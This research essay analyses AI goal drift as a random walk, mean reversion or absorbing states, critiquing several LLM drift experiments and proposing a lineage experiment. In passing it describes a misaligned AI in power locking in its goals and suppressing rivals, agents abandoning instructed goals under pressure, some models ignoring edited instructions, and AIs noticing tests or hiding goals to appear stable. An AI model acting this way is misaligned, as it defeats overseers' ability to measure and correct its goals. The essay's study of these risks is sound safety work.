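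A repeated phrase is not a goal, and nobody has measured the barriers between an AI's goals. Farid also points out that a model never returns to an earlier state, because its context keeps growing, so only the most recent tokens repeat in a loop. Still, the experiment shows that a real language model can have a state that looks permanent at one level of noise and temporary at another. A misaligned AI in power would presumably try to lower its own noise, and a modest reduction could make its goals last over any timescale people care about.

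A long stay can also end without a rare jump. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) studies networks that first memorise their training examples and much later learn the general rule behind them. The waiting times fitted a power law much better than the exponential law. The paper's proposed explanation is that weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's parameters during training, tilted the landscape until the barrier no longer held the network back, and the network then slid out slowly. If competition or some other steady push tilted an AI's landscape in this way, even a noiseless AI could leave a goal that had seemed permanent, and the direction of the push would determine where it went.

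### Selection for goals that last

Drift can favour stable goals even if nothing pulls an AI towards them, because the AI keeps losing unstable goals and getting new ones until it happens to get one that lasts.

In an online exchange, *Stuart, have you looked at AIs that don’t have utility functions?*, one participant argued that people should want an AI that sensibly updates its behaviour when it learns something new, rather than one with perfectly stable goals, because stability leads to "Clippy", the proverbial AI that turns everything into paperclips. Another participant replied that many stable outcomes are bad, and that an unstable system will eventually fall into one of them.

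The first participant asked why, in that case, normal people don't gradually turn into sociopaths. The answer was that people lack the power to ignore social pressure and evolution has made them robust. The second participant added that humans might lose this protection too if they started modifying themselves freely. A misaligned AI in power would have neither social pressure nor evolved robustness to protect it.

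The reply is right that an unstable system tends to end up in a stable state, as long as its chance of reaching one doesn't shrink too fast. Whether that state is bad depends on which goals are stable. Suppose that whenever the AI in the example loses its goal, it draws a new one at random from all eleven. It has a 50 percent chance per step of losing any ordinary goal but only a 1 percent chance of losing goal 0. It then keeps goal 0 for an average of 100 steps at a time and every other goal for an average of two. In the long run, it spends 100 of every 120 steps, or 83 percent of its time, at goal 0 and 1.7 percent at goal 10.

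If goal 10 were as stable as goal 0, each would have a long-run share of 46 percent. If the chance of losing goal 10 were only 0.1 percent per step, its share would be 89 percent. In all these cases, both goals come up equally often and the AI's first goal doesn't affect the long-run shares. The shares depend almost entirely on how well the AI keeps each goal, and a difference in this might be invisible for the first few steps.

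With the original numbers, this AI reaches goal 10 by the 1 percent deadline in 58 percent of runs. This is more often than the unbiased walk, because a single draw can take the AI there from any goal. It then usually loses goal 10 after a couple of steps.

Several writers have tried to work out which goals would last. In *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood*, TsviBT argues that a highly capable mind must keep changing deeply to gain knowledge, and that strong pursuits of many kinds act on everything inside it, so nothing in it lasts unless something makes it last. On this view, developers who want an AI that doesn't kill people have to know what would make that property last. TsviBT considers a reasoner that changes its beliefs but keeps the same rules for updating them, but doesn't think this solves the problem, because the rules a designer can write down are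 not what ultimately drives the mind. One respondent doubted that a very capable mind would think it worthwhile to keep rebuilding itself from the ground up.

Anthony Berglas argues in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* that the only goal that survives in the long run is to exist. Several AIs might all make paperclips until an error left one of them caring only about its own existence. That AI would slowly displace the rest because it would not spend resources on paperclips. He compares an initial goal to a pencil balanced on its point, which can stay up for a while but never rights itself after it falls.

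This argument holds only if the AI has rivals and the extra goal puts it at a disadvantage against them, which a slight concern for people might not do. Wanting to exist is also compatible with almost any long-term goal, including kind ones, because an AI that wants people to flourish has to exist to help them.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* proposes that selection instead favors intelligence itself. On this view, an AI that wants paperclips has to preserve the concept of a paperclip every time its understanding of physics changes, and each time this puts it at a slight disadvantage to rivals that directly value becoming more capable. The essay says explicitly that this gives humans no protection. One reader suggested that huge numbers of simple, quickly mutating agents might beat a few brilliant ones, citing ants, which are very successful without being clever.

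The essay treats lock-in as the best objection to its argument. An AI with a narrow goal might need to win only once, after which it could suppress every rival. The essay replies that controlling the world forever would be very hard, so the pressure to become more intelligent would continue. But an AI could respond by becoming more intelligent in the service of the goal it already has. If a single AI has no rivals, what matters most is how well it keeps each goal.

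For people, the most important assumption is whether any stable goal is compatible with humans. A reader of *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* raised the possibility that none is, because every human attempt to make values fully consistent has led somewhere unpleasant. The reader suggested looking for ways to live with values that never settle.

The participant who warned about bad stable outcomes had considered something similar, "a zone of stability, rather than a single point", but was not sure it would be easier to define. In the eleven-state example with goals 6 to 10 all compatible, this would be a fence between goals 5 and 6. An AI that began above the fence could keep changing its goals forever without endangering anyone. An AI that began at goal 3 would need a fence that it could cross going up but not coming down. If unbiased, it would then need to climb only three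 places, which it would do within the 1 percent deadline in 77 percent of runs.

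## How data could tell the models apart

An experimenter could in principle watch an AI's goals change and see whether they wander, return to an attractor or get stuck. A single run would rarely be enough, because a random walk can hover near one place for a long time by chance, and goals with an attractor can stray far from it before they come back. Many runs under the same conditions are more informative, because the models differ in how runs spread out and in whether runs with different starting goals become alike.

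### Spread, convergence and stopping

In an unbounded random walk, the variance across runs grows in proportion to the number of steps. If two groups of runs start with different goals, the gap between their averages never shrinks.

With a pull of strength θ, the variance across runs after time t is

V × (1 − e^(−2θt)), where V = σ²/2θ

It levels off at V, and the gap between the two groups shrinks to zero. With absorbing states, the runs stop changing one by one and collect at a few end points, and the gap between the groups can last forever.

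The eleven-state example gives these long-run figures for runs that start at goal 3 and runs that start at goal 8:

| Version | Average position, start at 3 | Average position, start at 8 | Typical spread, start at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased walk | 5 | 5 | 3.2 places |
| Attractor at goal 3 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.6 places |
| Both ends absorb | 3 | 8 | 4.6 places |

Because the row of goals has ends, the unbiased walk's spread levels off instead of growing indefinitely, and the two groups converge, just as they do with an attractor. To tell these two models apart, an experimenter has to measure the average change from each goal. In the unbiased walk, the average change is zero from each of goals 1 to 9. With the attractor at goal 3, the AI moves down an average of 0.4 places per step from goals 4 to 9 and up an average of 0.4 places from goals 1 and 2.

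A weak pull also takes a long time to show. With θ at 0.01, as in the earlier example, and random changes of a typical size of 1, the variances are:

| Steps | Variance, unbiased walk | Variance, weak pull |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 |

A variance estimated from 50 runs is typically off by about 20 percent, so the pull would be too small to detect after ten steps and fairly clear after a hundred.

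### Conversations that seem to settle down

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to fit a mean-reverting model to a language model's drift. They asked whether models move further and further from a user's goal as a conversation goes on. At every turn, they compared the test model with GPT-4.1, which they treated as an example of staying on the goal. They gave both models the same conversation and measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their next-token predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical and rises as they differ.

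The researchers tested three open models: LLaMA-3.1-8B, LLaMA-3.1-70B and Qwen2-7B. In the first task, a model rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules, such as exactly three bullet points, a formal academic tone and 100 to 200 words. Later turns included requests that conflicted with the rules, such as a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. In some runs, they repeated the rules at turns 3 and 6.

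The second task used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations about online shopping and flights. Each test model played a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, in conversations of about ten turns. Reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12 percent, depending on the model. They also raised the average rating for how well replies fitted the customer's goal, as scored by another model, o1, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4.

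Divergence did not keep growing in either task. Dongre and colleagues explain this by a restoring force, and they tested for one by fitting a straight line to the changes from turn to turn:

change in divergence = a + b × present divergence

If b is negative, high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise. The expected change is zero at −a/b, which they call the equilibrium. They give these fits for two of the open models and for GPT-4.1 compared with itself:

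| Model | Reminders | Slope b | Equilibrium | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.96 | 1.8 | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.25 | 0.6 | 63% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | No | −1.05 | 14.8 | 49% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | Yes | −1.01 | 15.7 | 28% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | No | −1.43 | 20.4 | 72% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Yes | −2.44 | 17.6 | 54% |

"Drift No More? Context Equilibria in Multi-Turn LLM Interactions" concludes that drift is a controllable equilibrium and that reminders consistently lower it. But with reminders, LLaMA-3.1-70B's equilibrium rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

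### Noise that looks like a pull

A negative slope can appear without a restoring force. Suppose a model never drifts, and its divergence is a constant plus fresh noise at every turn. If the noise adds 3 points at one turn, it adds nothing on average at the next, so divergence is expected to fall by 3 points. The slope is therefore −1. The fitted line explains half of the variation in the changes, because each change depends equally on the noise at two turns and the line accounts for only the first.

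The results look a lot like pure noise, which gives an average slope of −8/7, or −1.14, when there are only eight turns. The median of the six slopes is −1.15, and the lines explain 53 percent of the variation on average. In an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, the slope is −(1 − e^(−θ)), which lies between 0 and −1 and is close to 0 if the pull is gradual. A slope of −1 means that one turn's divergence gives no information about the next turn's, so there is no accumulated drift for a pull to undo.

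The slope of −2.44 causes a different problem. It implies that a divergence 1 point above the equilibrium will be 1.44 points below it at the next turn, then 2.1 above, with the swings continuing to grow. The fall from 20.4 to 17.6, Dongre and colleagues' example of the benefit of reminders, therefore ends at a value that the fitted model predicts divergence will move away from. The reminders came at fixed turns, so they may have produced a zigzag that a straight line describes badly.

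Short series also make a random walk look mean-reverting. The fitted line compares each value with the average of the same short series, and a walk that is unusually high for that series has usually risen from lower values or is about to fall to them. For a walk that moves up or down one place per turn, averaging over every possible eight-turn path gives a slope of −0.57, although the true slope is 0. The bias shrinks as the series gets longer, but after 100 steps it is still about −0.05. Someone who treated that slope as real would report a pull with a half-life of about 13 steps.

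The appendix to *Drift No More?* addresses only the simplest objection, that the negative slopes might be due to chance. Dongre and colleagues resampled the conversations many times and found that the slope's 95 percent confidence interval was entirely negative. However, pure noise and a short random walk would both be expected to give a negative slope, and the appendix doesn't compare the results with either. The rank correlations in the appendix are all values that seven data points can produce, so each line was probably fitted to seven changes.

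Another difficulty is that the measure compares a test model with GPT-4.1 rather than with the goal. A test model could follow every rule in wording that GPT-4.1 would never choose, or both models could abandon the goal and still stay close to each other. Dongre and colleagues accept that a different reference model could give different estimates, and as checks they report ratings from o1 and a measure of how similar the replies are in meaning. These checks don't always agree. In the customer-service task, LLaMA-3.1-8B got better ratings and a lower divergence with reminders, but its replies became slightly less similar to the reference.

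The experiment is still useful evidence that divergence doesn't grow quickly over eight or ten turns, but it can't rule out a slow random walk underneath the noise. For LLaMA-3.1-70B without reminders, changes typically fell about 4 points from the fitted line. A random walk with half-point steps would have added a spread of only 1.4 points by the eighth turn, but would add about 16 by the thousandth.

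A better test for a pull would be to check whether divergence climbs back to its earlier level at a steady rate after a reminder pushes it down. Drift did resume after a reminder in some of the conversations, but Dongre and colleagues did not measure how fast or how far divergence climbed back.

### Trading agents under pressure

Experiments with agents come closer to measuring goals, because an agent's purchases show what it is pursuing. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built a stock-trading simulation and gave four models the goal of either maximising profits or minimising emissions. News and emails in the simulation pushed each model towards the opposite goal without directly ordering it to change. Menon and colleagues later used the same simulation.

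Each condition used 20 random seeds and 30 simulated quarters of pressure. The drift score is 0 if the agent invests as much in the right stocks as it did without pressure, and it can rise to 1. When the instructions simply stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Both sets of scores were much lower when the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other.

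A single built-in attractor can't explain why the agents drifted in both directions. A steady push from outside fits better, since the agents moved towards whichever goal the messages favoured. The stronger drift towards low emissions might mean that the models also leaned that way themselves, but Arike and colleagues can't separate such a leaning from the effect of differences between the two sets of messages.

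In a second setup, the agents had to pursue profits first, as a means to an end, and switch to low emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The first phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters, and longer ones led to more drift in the ten quarters that followed. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held.

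To find the cause, Arike and colleagues then replaced the first phase with one long message that repeated a single token. The agents drifted much less, so the length of the context alone didn't explain the effect. When the researchers replaced the agents' earlier replies with random text, agents that had seen more of these replies drifted more. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

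If agents do copy their own past, none of the three simple models fits well, because the agent is pulled towards wherever it has already been. One example of such a process is an urn that starts with one red and one white ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles, and is equally likely to do so anywhere between 0 and 1. Different runs therefore level off at different places, much as in the absorbing-state model, although further draws can still change any mixture.

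Several features of the design make it hard to read a signature from the drift curves:

- The score covers all investments so far. An agent that obeyed for ten quarters and then bought only the wrong stocks would score 0.5 after 20 quarters and 0.67 after 30, if its budget stayed the same. The curve would seem to approach an equilibrium even though the agent had changed once and completely.
- The score counts any movement towards the instructed goal as 0. If pressure had no effect and noise moved the result by 0.1 in either direction, the average score would still be about 0.04.
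- Once an agent drifted, it received news articles that praised its new strategy. This would make drift last longer even if the agent had no tendency to stick to its new goal.
- In the setup with two phases, all 20 runs of a given agent continued from a single first phase. Arike and colleagues did this to keep the starting conditions the same, but it means that the 20 runs show little about how much separate histories would differ.

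### Agents that continue an earlier run

Menon and colleagues tested whether agents return to their original goal after drift. GPT-4o-mini managed the portfolio under pressure for 30 quarters and drifted away from the profit goal. Another model then took over for ten quarters, with that goal still in its instructions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had shown almost no drift in their own runs, mostly continued to move away from it.

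The recovery of the GPT models favours mean reversion, with the written instruction as the attractor. The other two models behaved more like the agents that copied their past. The same inherited history led to different outcomes depending on which model continued it, so results from one model may be weak evidence about another.

In another experiment, the same model acted in both phases. After it had pursued profits for 15 quarters, the researchers edited its original instructions to ask for low emissions, without announcing the change in the conversation. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, but the version of Claude that reasons before it answers usually switched.

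In this test, runs almost always followed one goal or the other completely. This pattern fits absorbing states, or two strong attractors, better than a random walk, which would leave many runs in between. However, the simulation offered only two goals, and the instructions told the agent to put its entire budget into one of them. Agents in the earlier experiments by Arike and colleagues did sometimes end up in between. When asked to state their goal after a long first phase, those that had drifted without outside pressure nearly always described a mixture of the two goals.

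These runs are also too short to show that a goal is absorbing. If an agent kept its old goal throughout ten runs of ten quarters each, the goal might still be only nearly absorbing. With a 3 percent chance of changing each quarter, the agent would keep the goal for an average of only about 33 quarters, but there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no change in all 100 quarters.

The comparison also depends on what researchers count as the present state. After a long first phase, some AI models put all their new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the old ones. Suppose an agent buys the wrong stocks for 32 quarters and the right ones for the next ten, with equal budgets and constant prices. Its drift score would still be 0.76, because most of its money would be in the old stocks. The score would then fall gradually, as it would under weak mean reversion, even though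 every purchase since the switch had been correct. Menon and colleagues count the unsold stocks as drift because the instructions covered the whole budget, which is reasonable as a test of obedience. But scoring new decisions separately would be a better way to tell the models of drift apart.

They also repeated the tests in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while news of deaths and complaints pushed it to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered from inherited drift there, and only Qwen3-235B stayed noticeably off its goal after taking over from a run under pressure. The rate at which a model returns to its goal in one setting may therefore not hold in another.

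### Distance from the first version

Comparing each version of an AI with the first version can reveal differences that comparing it with the previous version misses. For example, three systems might each move exactly one step length between versions. The first moves in a random direction each time, the second always moves in the same direction, and the third moves back and forth between two points. The distance between consecutive versions is the same in all three. But after 100 steps, the first system is typically ten step lengths from where it began, the second is 100 away, and the third is back at its starting point.

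In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) chose the first version for this reason. They had Qwen3-8B revise its own answers to 189 coding, mathematics and truthfulness tasks for up to 20 cycles. Their Goal Drift Index compares each new answer with the first one. It weights changes in meaning at 38 percent, the statistical distribution of answers at 29 percent, structure at 21 percent and vocabulary at 12 percent.

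The index rose at first and levelled off after three to five cycles, at roughly 0.35 for code and mathematics and slightly higher for truthfulness. It would tend to level off even without mean reversion. Three of its four parts can't exceed 1, so even an endless random walk would eventually stop raising them. Sahoo and colleagues also stopped a task if its index went above a threshold, which was 0.44 in the main results. This would have removed the runs that strayed too far and left those that looked stable.

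The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the share of tasks that converged: 27.5 percent in one place and 91.5 percent in another. More importantly, it counts any changed answer as "drift", so replacing a wrong solution with a correct one raises the index. The cycles changed only the prompt, not the model's parameters.

Comparing with the first version is still the better choice if an experimenter can make only one comparison, because it doesn't hide slow movement. But it can't distinguish an AI that starts far from its attractor from one that drifts to an absorbing goal, since both move a long way from their first version and then stop. Only runs from different starting points can tell them apart, as when two sets of self-training chains began with different language and became alike.

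### The same question about fossils

Palaeontologists have faced this problem for decades. They measure traits such as shell size in successive layers of rock to find out whether a lineage evolved in one direction, wandered or stayed much the same. Hunt (2007), in *The relative importance of directional change, random walks, and stasis*, fitted all three models to more than 250 such series and compared how well each explained the data. According to slides from a Paleontological Society short course, directional change fitted best in 5 percent of the series, a random walk in 49 percent and stasis in 46 percent. The series came from 53 lineages and had between 6 and 114 samples each.

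Hunt's version of stasis treats each value as independent of the one before, according to *Evolutionary Transition in the Late Neogene Planktonic Foraminiferal Genus Truncorotalia*. Such values are pure noise around a constant, the same pattern that gives a slope of −1 in the conversation data. Hunt treated this pattern as a separate model, which the analysis of conversations did not do.

The nearly even split suggests that different goals in the same AI, or the same goal in different AIs, could follow different models. Even the best of a few simple models may describe goal drift poorly. *Simple versus complex models of trait evolution and stasis* (Hunt, Hopkins and Lidgard, 2015) found this problem in some fossil lineages.

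Measuring how differences grow over time has helped to rule out some models of evolution. *Fluctuating selection* describes an analysis of a large set of evolutionary changes in which a model with a randomly wandering optimum failed, mainly because it predicted that differences would grow substantially.

Biologists have also argued about whether they find mean reversion too easily. Cooper, Thomas and colleagues (2016), in *A cautionary note on the use of Ornstein Uhlenbeck models*, showed that tests often wrongly favour the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model, especially with small datasets. Measurement error makes this worse, because a value that is too high by mistake is usually followed by a lower one, which looks like a return to the average. A 2023 reply, *A cautionary note on*, disputes how much these findings matter for studies of adaptation. But anyone who fits a mean-reverting model to eight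 turns of a conversation should take the warning seriously, because the series is very short and the measurements are noisy.

Measurement error also makes random walks hard to identify. Ergon (2026), in *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, found that with realistic errors, the size of a lineage's random steps is extremely difficult to estimate. The estimated variance of the steps often comes out negative, which is impossible, so researchers have to set it to zero. The fitted model is then a steady trend plus error, even if the lineage did take random steps.

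Gaps in the record add to the problem. *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions* notes that two neighbouring samples may be less than a thousand years apart or more than half a million. Someone who studied only the models that AI companies release would face similar gaps, because one release may follow a few internal training runs and the next hundreds. Hunt also suggests that directional evolution may be rare in the data because it is usually too brief to show up in the samples. Similarly, a short burst of competition between AIs could change their goals a lot between two tests.

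### An experiment that could decide

None of these studies combines many independent lineages, different starting goals, long runs and a good measure of goals. An experiment that did could use small models and harmless goals. For example, researchers could train 200 copies of a model, 50 for each of four goals, such as preserving books or saving water. Each copy would start its own lineage, in which each model helps to train its successor, for 500 generations.

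The goals would have to come from training, because an instruction that stays in the context can itself act as an attractor. The researchers would also need lineages from several base models. If lineages from the same base model converge but those from different base models don't, the attractor probably comes from the base model. Restarting from the base model can itself create a pull, so each successor should start from its lineage's base model in half of the lineages and be a modified copy of its predecessor in the other half.

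Measuring the goals would be the hardest part. A single test would mostly show habits specific to that test, as the differences between the trading and emergency-room results suggest. An AI that cares about books should protect them when it divides a library's budget, plans a rescue from a flood or writes rules for a recycling plant, even if it must give up something else it wants. Researchers would need many such situations and should keep some of them out of all training. They should also test each generation with several equivalent sets of questions. The disagreement between the sets gives the measurement error, which they can subtract from the variance across lineages.

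Models may behave differently if they notice a test, and Menon and colleagues found explicit signs of this in some of their agents' transcripts. An AI that deliberately hid its goals could make them look perfectly stable.

If the variance across lineages keeps growing in proportion to the number of generations and the four groups stay apart, the goals follow a random walk. If the variance levels off and the groups merge, the goals may be mean-reverting, but a bounded random walk would also make the groups merge. The researchers should therefore check whether the average change points towards one place from every side, as it would under mean reversion. If lineages stop changing at a few goals, and more of the book-loving ones end up at one goal than at another, absorbing states are the better description.

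The test would be much stronger if, halfway through, the researchers retrained a random half of the lineages just enough to shift their goals a little. The gap between the shifted and unshifted lineages would last under a random walk, but under mean reversion it would close at a rate that gives θ directly, without the bias of fitting a line to one short series. A lineage that protected its goal would undo the shift or try to prevent it, whereas one that had merely lost all its other values might accept the new goal and keep it. Larger shifts would then show how far goals can move from an attractor and still return to it.

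Even this experiment would be too small to detect very rare changes. If all 200 lineages kept their goals for all 500 generations, researchers would have observed 100,000 steps without a change, but the chance of a change per step could still plausibly be as high as about 3 in 100,000. In the earlier example, an AI that revises its goals daily and has to keep them for 300 years needed a chance below about 1 in 11 million per revision. To confirm that by observation alone, researchers would need more than 30 million steps without a change.
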